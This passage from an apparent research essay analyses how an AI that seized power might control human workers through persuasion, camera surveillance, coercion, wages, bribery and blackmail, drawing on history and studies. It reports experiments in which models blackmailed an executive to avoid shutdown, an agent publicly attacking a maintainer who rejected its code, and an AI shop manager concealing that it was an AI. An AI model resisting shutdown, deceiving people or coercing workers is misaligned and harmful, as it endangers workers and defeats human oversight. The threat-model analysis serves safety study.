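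Persuasion worked far less well when people were using a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved support for a specific basic-income plan by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

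The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject. Those who did usually read a few sentences about it, which had much less effect than a full conversation. Even so, people in this group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

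These results suggest that an AI would have difficulty persuading people while staying hidden. They are less relevant to an AI that rules openly, because it could make a conversation part of every shift, much as planters could order people to attend a sermon. Participants in the other experiments were also a captive audience, though to a lesser degree, because researchers were paying them to talk.

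But an AI that ruled openly would be talking to people who knew what it wanted. The evidence is mixed on how much this would weaken its persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a stronger warning, that AI can have motives of its own and may present only one side. This cut the change in their political views by about half.

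The topic may explain the difference. Facts count heavily against most conspiracy theories, so an argument can succeed even when the listener distrusts whoever makes it. Political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, and a warning reminds people that they are hearing only one side. Whether to obey an AI is much more like a political question. Workers who knew that the AI had seized power would also have a better reason to distrust it than people who had only read a warning.

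### Other voices

In these experiments, each participant heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing for the other side. Real workers would also hear from relatives, unions, governments and other AIs. Lin's team could move voters toward either candidate, which suggests that a rival AI could undo some of what the first had done. Anyone with a copy of the ruling AI might even be able to instruct it to argue for a strike. Human organizers would have a chance too, since the elite debaters achieved almost two thirds of the AI's effect while talking to strangers, and a colleague of ten years might do better.

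Slaveholders silenced rival voices. They passed laws against teaching enslaved people to read, and from 1835 Southern postmasters refused to deliver antislavery mail. An AI would similarly have to keep other AIs and organizers away from its workers. Somebody would have to enforce those restrictions, so persuasion could reduce the AI's use of force only if the AI was already able to use force.

Workers could also compare what the AI had told each of them. Jones's catechism taught everyone the same answers, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. But if an AI promised one technician the night shift and promised another that the night shift would be abolished, it would leave a written record of both promises. Since personalization adds so little to persuasion, a careful AI would probably tell everyone the same story. It would then lose much of the benefit of talking to people separately,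 and workers could all use the same rebuttal if one of them found a good one.

An AI would argue better than any planter or preacher, and to far more people. But it would need to persuade a larger share of them than a politician, who can win with half the voters, because a few holdouts at a chokepoint could be enough to stop it. Suppose 10 percent of the 50 technicians at a data center were willing to shut it down, and persuasion cut this to 5 percent. That would be a great success by the standards of these experiments, but two or three technicians would still be willing, and the AI would have to find them before they acted.

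## Watching the workforce

An AI would have to watch all fifty technicians to find two or three willing saboteurs among them. Human masters could not watch everyone, because watchers needed food, sleep and pay, and might ignore what they saw. Cameras and software would remove much of the cost of watching.

### What supervision cost a master

On February 5, 1760, George Washington sat down at Mount Vernon, his Virginia plantation, to watch his carpenters. The day before, four enslaved men had hewed 120 feet of timber between them, starting at ten o'clock. Washington timed two of them, Tom and Mike, and noted in his diary that each finished 20 feet in an hour and a quarter. He calculated that a man should manage 125 feet in a winter day, about four times what each had averaged when nobody was timing them.

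Washington had spent more than an hour watching two men, and by 1799 more than 300 enslaved people lived on his five farms, so he relied on overseers. In 1789 he told one to stay with the workers constantly, because most would slow down or stop when the overseer's back was turned.

Overseers had interests of their own. Some planters paid them a share of the crop, so an overseer who might lose his job at the end of the year had good reason to wear out the soil and the workers. Enslaved drivers often had reasons to go easy. Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers sold into slavery, became a driver on a Louisiana cotton plantation. He wrote that he learned to snap his whip within a hair's breadth of people without touching them, and that if their owner was watching from a distance, they squirmed and screamed as they had agreed to.

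Planters could replace some of the watching with measurement. Northup's owner had each person's cotton weighed every evening and whipped those who had picked too little. But measurements could be wrong too, because pickers on some plantations added stones or water to their baskets.

### East Germany's informers

The Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, came much closer than any planter to watching everyone. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. There was one staff member or informer for every 59 people, and one full-time staff member for every 180.

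Informers joined for different reasons, including conviction, small favors and fear of blackmail, and the Stasi could not be sure of their loyalty. Two longtime informers, Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, each led a new opposition party as the regime was collapsing.

In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups, with roughly 2,500 members. On October 9, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Stasi had good information about activists, but it could not tell from its files what everyone else would do once a march looked safe, which many of the marchers probably had not known themselves.

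### The price of watching one worker

The savings from using an AI instead of a human watcher depend partly on what the human costs. Suppose a human watcher costs $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits. Watching one employee for a 2,000-hour work year would cost $50,000. If the watcher divides her time among fifty employees, each costs $1,000 a year to watch and gets an average of 72 seconds of her attention per hour.

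For the AI, assume that:

- a camera takes one picture of the employee every second, or every ten seconds, and each picture amounts to 260 tokens;
- once a minute, an AI model reads the new pictures and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes a 100-token note;
- a small model costs $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written, and a stronger one costs $3 and $15, roughly in line with list prices from early 2026.

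With a picture every second, the model would read about 1.93 billion tokens in a year and write 12 million.

| Watcher | How closely it watches | Cost per employee per year |
|---|---|---|
| One human per employee | Constantly | $50,000 |
| One human per fifty employees | 72 seconds per hour | $1,000 |
| Stronger AI model | One picture per second | about $6,000 |
| Stronger AI model | One picture every ten seconds | about $920 |
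| Small AI model | One picture per second | about $500 |
| Small AI model | One picture every ten seconds | about $80 |

These figures leave out cameras, networks and storage. The saving also depends on whether a cheap model is good enough. Constant watching by the small model would cost half as much as paying a human to look at each person 2 percent of the time, but the stronger model would cost six times as much as the human.

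False alarms would add to the cost. The model would write 120,000 notes about each employee in a year. If one in a thousand raised a false alarm, a person or a machine would have to check 120 of them. A person who spent five minutes on each would need ten hours, which would add $250 per employee.

For an AI that owned its hardware, watching workers would mainly use up computing capacity. Watching 10 million people at one picture per second would mean reading about 53 trillion tokens a day. That is almost three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's daily output in 2025, although reading a token takes less computing than generating one. An AI short of chips would probably watch people at chokepoints closely and others only now and then. Even so, it could watch far more people than any planter could, and its cameras would not cover for workers as a human overseer might.

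### Surveillance and protest in China

Surveillance helps a ruler only if it changes what people do. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that AI surveillance can do this. It compares Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more of the technology after unrest in their area.

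The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Good weather makes protests more likely, and it doesn't depend on what the police have bought. It increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won police contracts also went on to develop more new software, for commercial customers as well as the government, so the police purchases helped fund better tools of control.

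A later paper by the same team, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years when they faced domestic unrest. This shows demand for the technology, but not that it worked as well abroad.

The Chinese results are based on unrest reported in the news, so censorship may have affected them. The technology also had a large police force behind it. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance still depends more on people than on machines. Using local governments' figures, he estimates that about 1 percent of the population are informants, close to the share of East Germans who informed for the Stasi.

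In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Police used phone data and cameras to identify protesters, then called them or went to their homes. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. An AI that captured a government like China's would gain both the cameras and the police, making it much more powerful than an AI that had only the cameras.

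### Software as a supervisor

Many companies already use software for part of a supervisor's job. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD study, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90 percent said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. The study counted simple scheduling programs as well as systems that rate or discipline people. Almost two thirds of the managers had some concern about the tools, such as reasoning they could not follow or unclear responsibility for a bad decision.

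Workers describe narrower forms of monitoring. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (González Vázquez et al., 2025) reports on a survey of about 70,000 workers across the European Union. Some 37 percent said their employer used digital tools to monitor their working hours.

It is much less clear that monitoring makes people work better. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined results from 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance on average, though monitoring slightly increased stress and lowered job satisfaction.

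Monitoring can work well when misconduct leaves clear traces in data. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by servers. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 percent, apparently because servers put more effort into selling. Careful maintenance is harder to monitor this way because it leaves no record comparable to a till's record of sales.

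The companies in these studies all had human managers above the software. The founders of Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses, expect this to change. In a post that RetailWire quotes, they predict that AI will replace the managers of blue-collar workers before it replaces the workers, because robots are developing more slowly.

### The AI that ran a shop

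In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique with an AI manager called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired people to do the physical work.

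Luna advertised the jobs on the hiring site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some got an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. It said that putting this in the listing would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role."

Luna gave its staff instructions over Slack. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, reported that Luna once scheduled nobody for three days by mistake. Luna also watched the staff through security cameras. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour and then tightened the handbook's rules on phones. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called that moment "dystopian."

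Luna was much less strict about lateness. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Luna's handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if they continued. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17. It sometimes replied "no worries" when told of a late arrival, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

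The worker also ignored direct orders. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop with nobody else there.

Months after Luna wrote its handbook, it had lost track of the rules. Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for them and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. Staff also had to tell Luna that the worker had already received warnings, although The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings itself.

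Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026), but it could not meet with anyone in person. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment.

Andon Labs, not Luna, was the workers' legal employer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company guaranteed their pay and gave them full legal protection. They therefore had little to fear from Luna. One worker called his manager "a damn near non-entity" and told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

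Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the late worker much sooner. The case is weak evidence about what a more determined AI could do, because a simple program that counted late arrivals would have fixed the worst failure. The model behind Luna has also changed since PYMNTS described it as Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published in December, shows Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model might remember its own rules but would still need someone to unlock the shop.

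### What cameras leave undone

An AI can have a lot of information about a workplace without understanding how the work gets done. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, with an AI manager called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could laugh about it, and they put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame." A similar mistake at a power plant could injure someone or stop the generators, and resentful workers might not warn the AI.

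An AI would find it harder to detect workers' intentions than to track physical goods. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 technicians would be willing to shut down their data center, and that software correctly flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 45 willing technicians and about 48 innocent ones, and miss five. If the AI removed everyone flagged, it would lose 93 skilled people and still have five who might act. The innocent technicians' friends might also become less loyal.

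Software that predicts which workers might try to shut down the AI could be more accurate if it read their messages. But it would have almost no examples to learn from, because few people have ever shut down a data center to stop an AI. It might flag someone who complains all day but would never act, and miss a quiet colleague who is waiting for the right moment. Surveillance would probably be better at keeping discontented workers from finding one another, since few would speak openly in front of a camera.

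**Punishment** would be a separate problem from surveillance. Software can impose some penalties by itself. A ride-hailing company can close a driver's account in seconds, and an AI could cancel a technician's pass or stop her wages. But losing a job only frightens people who want to keep it. Masters used patrols, chains and whips on people who wanted to leave, and an AI would still need guards or machines to stop a technician from walking out, even if its cameras clearly showed her leaving.

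An AI might keep a worker in the building by locking the doors remotely, but that wouldn't make her repair the cooling system, and she would be locked in with equipment she could damage.

Close central control also causes problems when the controller fails. In June, two doctors tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee could not accept any form of payment because nobody had given permission, The Next Web reports, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. An AI that let its workers make few decisions could lose a lot of output in every outage, but letting them make more would give them more ways to resist.

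Workers also learn to manipulate the measure, as the pickers did when they put stones in their baskets. In 2019, the television station WJLA reported on Uber and Lyft drivers who waited together at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. Just before a flight landed, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers logged back in to collect it.

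The apps had counted the available drivers correctly, but the drivers had worked out how the count was used and logged off together to lower it. This was a small strike, and the software raised their pay in response. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, found Uber drivers in London and New York discussing similar tactics in online forums, where they could compare notes without a shared workplace.

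A company can look for such patterns and penalize the drivers involved. An AI that controlled power plants could do the same, but it would depend on its technicians for much of what it knew about the machines. If a crew reported that a pump needed three days of work instead of one, the AI could check the video, the pump's sensors and the time that other crews took. Those checks would expose one slow crew, but if all the crews slowed down together, the AI would have no honest crew to compare them with.

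## Whether an AI could pay instead of coercing

Most of the people who run power plants and chip factories already work for wages and can quit, so an AI that kept paying them would change less than one that tried to hold them by force. Crews that wanted to keep their jobs would also have less reason to slow their work together than coerced crews would. Historical masters could have paid wages too, and economists have tried to explain why so many of them used threats instead.

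### When threats are cheaper than wages

A free worker takes a job only if the pay makes up for her effort and for what she could have had elsewhere. Threats make refusing worse, so she will accept less:

*wage* ≥ *cost of effort* + *outside option* − *threats*

Suppose a worker would need $40 to make up for the fatigue of a day's work, and her best alternative is worth $160 a day. She will work for $200. If refusing would bring a punishment that she would pay $120 to avoid, she will work for $80. The threat saves her employer $120 a day, so the employer gains from it as long as the guards, patrols and locked gates that enforce it cost less than that.

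*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) builds a model on this condition. In the model, "guns" means anything an employer can use to make refusal worse, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. The employer decides how much to spend on guns and offers a contract that rewards success and punishes failure. The worker either accepts the contract or suffers the punishment for refusing and escapes. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, which determines her chance of success.

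The employer pays the worker only when she succeeds. If a threat lets him cut this payment by a dollar, he saves 50 cents on average when she succeeds half the time, and 90 cents when she succeeds nine times out of ten. Coercion is therefore worth more to an employer who wants a lot of effort, since effort raises her chance of success, *a*. He adds guns until the cost of one more unit equals *a*.

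It follows that masters whose products are worth more will use more coercion. Workers with better alternatives face less of it, because getting them to work hard costs more and employers settle for less effort. Coercion also makes people worse off overall, since the employer spends money on guns only to transfer benefits from the worker to himself.

On this reasoning, an AI would have more to gain from coercing chip engineers than a planter had from coercing field hands, because chips are so valuable. But chip engineers also have much better alternatives than field hands had.

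### Does a shortage of workers set them free?

Engineers who can run an advanced chip factory are scarce, and the economist Evsey Domar thought scarce labor made serfdom and slavery worthwhile. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. If land is free, peasants will not work for a landowner for less than they could earn on their own farms, which leaves the landowner no income unless the state stops the peasants from leaving.

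Russia was his main example. From the late fifteenth century, the government gave land to the soldiers it needed for its wars. Peasants then moved away to newly conquered territory along the Volga, and landowners competed for those who stayed. Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later.

The plague that reached Western Europe in the 1340s also made workers scarce, yet serfdom did not return to England. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this, and that politics must have mattered too.

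Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a shortage of workers can either encourage or discourage coercion. It raises the price of the goods workers make, which makes coercion more profitable, but it also raises the wages other employers offer, which makes coercion less profitable. The result depends on which effect is stronger. In Western Europe, serfs could run away to cities that needed workers. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker cities, while Western buyers kept the price of its grain high, and landlords there increased their control over serfs.

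Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested whether scarcer labor increased coercion in 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance it did, though the effect weakened as land per worker grew. Bohemia's landlords already had legal power over their serfs, so the study offers evidence about how severely masters coerce people already under their control, but little evidence about whether free workers will lose their freedom.

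An AI that controlled only one chip company would be like a Western European landlord, since its engineers could go to a rival. If it controlled every chip company, it would be more like a landlord in Eastern Europe.

### Fear and careful work

Threats may also suit some kinds of work better than others. The economic historian Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished effort-intensive work, such as digging ditches, from care-intensive work, such as tending vines. He argued that fear of pain makes people work harder but also makes them anxious, and so careless. Resentful workers may also do damage on purpose. On this account, masters would have used pain where they needed effort and rewards where they needed attention and goodwill.

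To support his claim about anxiety, Fenoaltea cited an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack fire their rifles. Historians have since seriously questioned that figure. His evidence from farming is stronger. Around 1860, the average slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of buildings, animals, tools and other property that a careless worker could ruin, equal to a quarter of the slave's own price. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements were worth about as much as the slave who looked after them. Gangs in the American South worked under the whip, while the Roman farming writer Columella recommended overseers who could manage without cruelty. Roman owners may not have followed his advice.

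Another explanation is that masters used rewards when they could not tell how hard someone had tried. Dari-Mattiacci argues in *Slavery and Freedom* that when effort is easy to see, threatening people costs a master less than rewarding them, because he does not have to punish those who obey but would have to pay them a reward every time. When results are a poor guide to effort, he will often punish people who did their best, injuring slaves he has paid to buy and train.

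If Dari-Mattiacci is right, better cameras and sensors would let an AI use threats even for skilled work, because it could judge more accurately who had tried. On Fenoaltea's account, surveillance would not be enough, because threats would make a technician anxious and she would make mistakes even if the AI judged her fairly.

A third reason, from Acemoglu and Wolitzky, is that coerced workers avoid learning skills that are useful only to their current employer, because becoming more productive would lead the employer to coerce them more. The workers might even damage the employer's equipment to make coercing them less worthwhile.

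### Slaves and prisoners who earned rewards

In the 1850s, William Weaver used slaves to make iron at two sites in Virginia. Dew reconstructed Weaver's methods from account books and letters in *Disciplining Slave Ironworkers in the Antebellum South* (1974). Weaver gave each man a task, such as cutting one and a half cords of wood a day, and paid for anything beyond it. A wood chopper earned 40 cents for each extra cord, the same rate as a white chopper. Four men named Willoughby earned between $10.50 and $13.50 each in 1858. Three of them used some of the money to buy time at home, at 50 cents a day.

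Other Virginia ironmasters used the whip, and Weaver could have done the same. But Dew points out that too much force could have led to escapes, arson or sabotage by skilled men. Weaver also rented as many as a hundred slaves a year, and owners often asked the slaves where they wanted to go. In 1830, one owner told Weaver that he had hired out a man named Isaac elsewhere because Isaac was so unwilling to return. Sam Williams, a master refiner whom Weaver owned, did extra work only when he chose to, according to a Kirkus review of Dew's later book, *Bond of Iron*.

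The ironworks support Fenoaltea's argument only in part. He noted that ironmasters preferred pay to the whip, unlike mine operators, but Weaver also paid ore miners and wood choppers, whose work needed more muscle than care. Competition for labor probably explains these payments better. The yearly rent for a man rose from about $50 in the 1820s to $135 or more in 1855, which made a bad reputation more expensive. Weaver also paid only for work beyond the basic task, which he still got through the threat of force, without paying the workers.

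Roman masters sometimes offered freedom as a reward. Dari-Mattiacci reports that they mostly used punishment for simple work and rewards for work that needed thought and initiative, and that some former slaves became richer than senators. In Fenoaltea's comparison, American owners freed about 0.06 percent of slaves a year in the 1850s, while a rough estimate from tax records suggests that Romans freed about 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year in the first century BC.

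The difference fits his theory, because more Roman slaves did skilled work as clerks, craftsmen and agents. But Southern states also passed laws that made it hard to free slaves, and American slavery, unlike Roman slavery, was based on race. We can't tell from this comparison how much each of these causes mattered.

Soviet prison laboratories, known as *sharashki*, are harder to reconcile with the idea that fear ruins careful work. Andrei Tupolev and his team designed the Tu-2, a successful bomber, while they were prisoners. According to CEPA, a think tank, the authorities motivated scientists by threatening to send them to worse camps if they did not produce results quickly. The threat was serious, since about a quarter of all Soviet camp prisoners died in 1942 and about a quarter in 1943.

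But the laboratories also offered rewards, including better food and sometimes release, as when the government freed Tupolev in 1941. Many of the prisoners also cared about aircraft or wanted their country to win the war, but an AI's prisoners might not have such motives.

Soviet managers used both threats and rewards, even with ordinary prisoners. *Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, describes the camp at Norilsk, an Arctic mining complex that produced a quarter of the country's nickel by 1954. Prisoners who beat their quotas could get better food, cash and, in some years, shorter sentences. Those who fell short got less to eat, which could leave them too weak to meet the next quota. The rewards were often small. In 1942, an engineer whose proposal was worth 185,100 rubles received 100 rubles and the right to eat engineers' meals.

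### Chip factories and power grids

A chip worker can ruin far more than a Roman vine dresser could. TSMC's 2024 plan for three factories in Arizona involved more than $65 billion of investment and about 6,000 jobs, or almost $11 million per worker. An advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps to make. If a worker contaminates a batch early, the damage may not show for weeks, and it may look like an accident.

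Both main explanations of rewards therefore suggest that an AI would have reason to pay chip engineers, because their work requires care and it is hard to tell whether they have been careful. Even with good monitoring, an AI that relied on punishment would sometimes punish careful engineers, just as it would flag some innocent technicians as saboteurs.

Work on a power grid is more varied. Clearing trees from under power lines mostly takes effort, and a camera on a drone can check the result. Repairing a live high-voltage line takes great care, and a frightened worker could make a mistake that kills her or blacks out a district. An AI might use threats for some of these jobs and pay for others. Masters sometimes divided work this way. Fenoaltea notes that in the silver mines of Potosí, in colonial Bolivia, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, while free men did the skilled cutting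 at the rock face.

Coercion would work best in the mining, hauling and construction parts of the chip and energy supply chains. The people who do this work now are often poor and have few alternatives, so they would also be the cheapest to pay.

### What the payroll would cost

The table shows what an AI would spend if it paid every worker $50,000 a year. For comparison, Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026.

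| Workers | Yearly payroll | Compared with the four companies' capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 million | What they spend in about 35 minutes |
| 1 million | $50 billion | About 7 percent |
| 30 million | $1.5 trillion | About twice as much |

The smallest workforce is the one Cotra imagines once robots do most physical work, and the largest is in the range she and Lee consider necessary today. The largest workforce's payroll would be a little over 1 percent of what the world produces in a year. The wage is too low for American chip engineers but much higher than most of the world's miners earn.

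Utilities, mines and chipmakers already pay these workers out of what their customers spend, so an AI would not have to find most of this money. If it left the companies running, it would only have to pay its own bills for chips and electricity, as AI companies do now. The workers would keep their managers, pay dates and pensions. The AI would also avoid the trouble of recruiting strangers for odd jobs on a site like RentAHuman. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing there.

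A planter lived on the difference between what his slaves produced and what he spent on them, and paying them ordinary wages would have taken much of it. An AI would have no use for food, houses or servants. If it mainly wanted computing power, it could let people keep most of what they now consume.

That might change as the AI grew. If it took more and more of the world's electricity, copper and land, prices would rise, and its workers would become poorer even if it paid them in full, because a salary of $50,000 would buy less each year.

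### Money and promises

An AI could pay people in ordinary money, in cryptocurrency, or in things they want, such as medicine, software or electricity. Ordinary money would be easiest while the AI stayed hidden, because banks would treat its payments like any others. If people discovered the takeover, governments that the AI did not control could freeze its accounts. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, but workers would still need someone to accept it for food.

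Money can stay in use after a government stops backing it. In 1993, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq canceled an older series of banknotes. People in the Kurdish north, which it no longer controlled, kept using them, and the old notes held their value better than the new ones. They worked as money because people expected others to accept them and nobody was printing more.

But money motivates people only if there is something to buy. In Germany after the Second World War, price controls left shops nearly empty, and many workers skipped shifts to barter for food in the countryside. In June 1948, the western zones introduced a new currency and soon lifted many of the controls. Goods reappeared in the shops, and by October workers were missing less than half as many hours as in May. If an AI disrupted farms and shops during its takeover, its technicians might likewise skip work even if it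 paid them on time.

Workers would also have to believe that the AI would keep its promises. Weaver's slaves could not sue him for unpaid overwork. They did extra work because he had paid for it before, and he knew they would stop if he stopped paying. Roman slaves saved up to buy their freedom with money that legally belonged to their masters, as Fenoaltea points out, so they too relied on a master's habit of keeping his word.

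Larger promises are easier to break. Soviet camps in the 1930s gave prisoners who beat their quotas days off their sentences. In 1939, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, ended this system and cancelled the days prisoners had already earned. Borodkin and Ertz report that he did this because the camps were losing their best workers after only a third or half of their sentences. The camps later needed the reward again, and Norilsk brought it back in 1950.

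An AI would have the same reason to break a promise to let its best engineers go. It could make smaller promises more believable by paying daily, so that workers never risked more than a day's work, or by paying in advance, an option that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* includes in its model. It could also leave courts and banks under human control, so that workers could enforce their contracts against it. But then judges could rule against it, and it would have given up some of the control that defines a takeover.

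A newly trained model could also ignore a promise made by an earlier model, as a planter's heirs could ignore his promises.

### Bribes and threats together

Colombian drug traffickers offered judges and police officers *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella used the phrase as the title of a 2006 paper about why people use bribes and threats together.

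Suppose a safety inspector would sign a false report for no less than $100,000. If refusing would also bring harm that she would pay $70,000 to avoid, a bribe of $30,000 is enough. A master can pay low wages for the same reason. The threat adds little expense because nobody has to carry it out if she accepts the money. The paper adds that such threats deter capable people from public office. Power companies might similarly struggle to hire good inspectors if people knew that an AI was threatening inspectors.

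An AI with no weapons could still threaten to reveal a secret, ruin a reputation or get someone fired. Bribing an inspector would also give the AI a new secret to use against her. She could go to prison if it exposed the bribe, so she might do the next favor without being paid.

Blackmail becomes riskier as it involves more people. If an AI threatened 100 people and each had a 5 percent chance of going to the police, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one of them would. Blackmail is therefore a better way to control a few inspectors or executives than a whole workforce. As with hired guards, an offer of amnesty would make refusing less risky.

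### Would AI models use blackmail?

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several companies handled email for a fictional business. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in about 80 percent. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

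The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates do not show how often a model would choose blackmail when it had better options. Some models may have been playing along with an obviously artificial story. But in a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model used blackmail 55 percent of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the time when it concluded it was being tested.

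Newer models do much better. In 2026, Anthropic reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. That is progress, but the test is now well known, and a model that recognizes it may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Another Anthropic experiment from 2026 suggests that the tendency can be easy to bring out. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of trials. The rate rose to 72 percent when researchers strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model associated with desperation, and fell to zero when they strengthened one associated with calm.

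An AI agent has also put pressure on a real person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used plotting program Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. This was not blackmail, because the agent did not offer to keep quiet in exchange for anything, and the post did not get the code accepted. But Shambaugh had some control over which code was accepted, and the agent tried to make refusing harmful to him.

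Each of these cases involves one person and one decision. To keep engineers in their jobs through blackmail, an AI would need a damaging secret about each of them, and they would have to keep fearing exposure more than they hated the work. No experiment has tested whether an AI could do this.

### When every employer answers to the same AI

A technician who works for an AI, earns a good salary and can leave when she likes is not doing coerced labor, but she might still be living under an AI takeover. The AI could let her choose her job while it decided how much electricity her city got, what the police did and which laws applied to her. People in dictatorships also change jobs without gaining a say in who governs.

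Being able to quit would at least protect a worker from the worst treatment, as long as she had somewhere else to go. An AI that ran one power company would have to treat its line workers about as well as other companies did. If the same AI controlled every employer, a worker who quit would still be under it in her next job.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests how quickly this protection could disappear. In the model, a worker who escapes from one coercive employer has probability γ of ending up with another. Her outside option is what she could earn in a free job, minus γ/(1 − γ) times the average amount of coercion. That multiplier is one when γ is one half and nine when γ is nine tenths. The last few independent employers would therefore matter a great deal, even to people who never worked for them.

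In 1950, the director of the Norilsk plant reported that it had 25,000 "free" workers. According to Borodkin and Ertz, about 20,000 of them were former prisoners, exiles or people the state had forcibly resettled. They earned wages, but many could not legally leave the city, and the former prisoners did not get the extra pay that other workers received for living in the Arctic.

After the American Civil War, Southern states tried to limit the choices of newly freed people. Mississippi's laws of 1865 required Black workers to have written proof of a job every January, and those who quit before their contracts ended lost the wages they had already earned that year. Planters needed the legislature to pass these laws and sheriffs to enforce them, and still competed with one another for workers. An AI that controlled every employer could limit workers' choices without such laws, by offering the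 same low wage everywhere and refusing to hire anyone who had quit.

Such an AI would be in a stronger position than a planter, because it could set the terms of everyone's work without paying guards to keep people on the job. Workers could still live for a while on savings, grow their own food or move to a country the AI did not control. If they all stopped work on the same day, the AI would have no one else to hire. It would have to offer better terms, find people willing to force them back, or wait for their savings to run out.

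## What changes when the dependence is temporary

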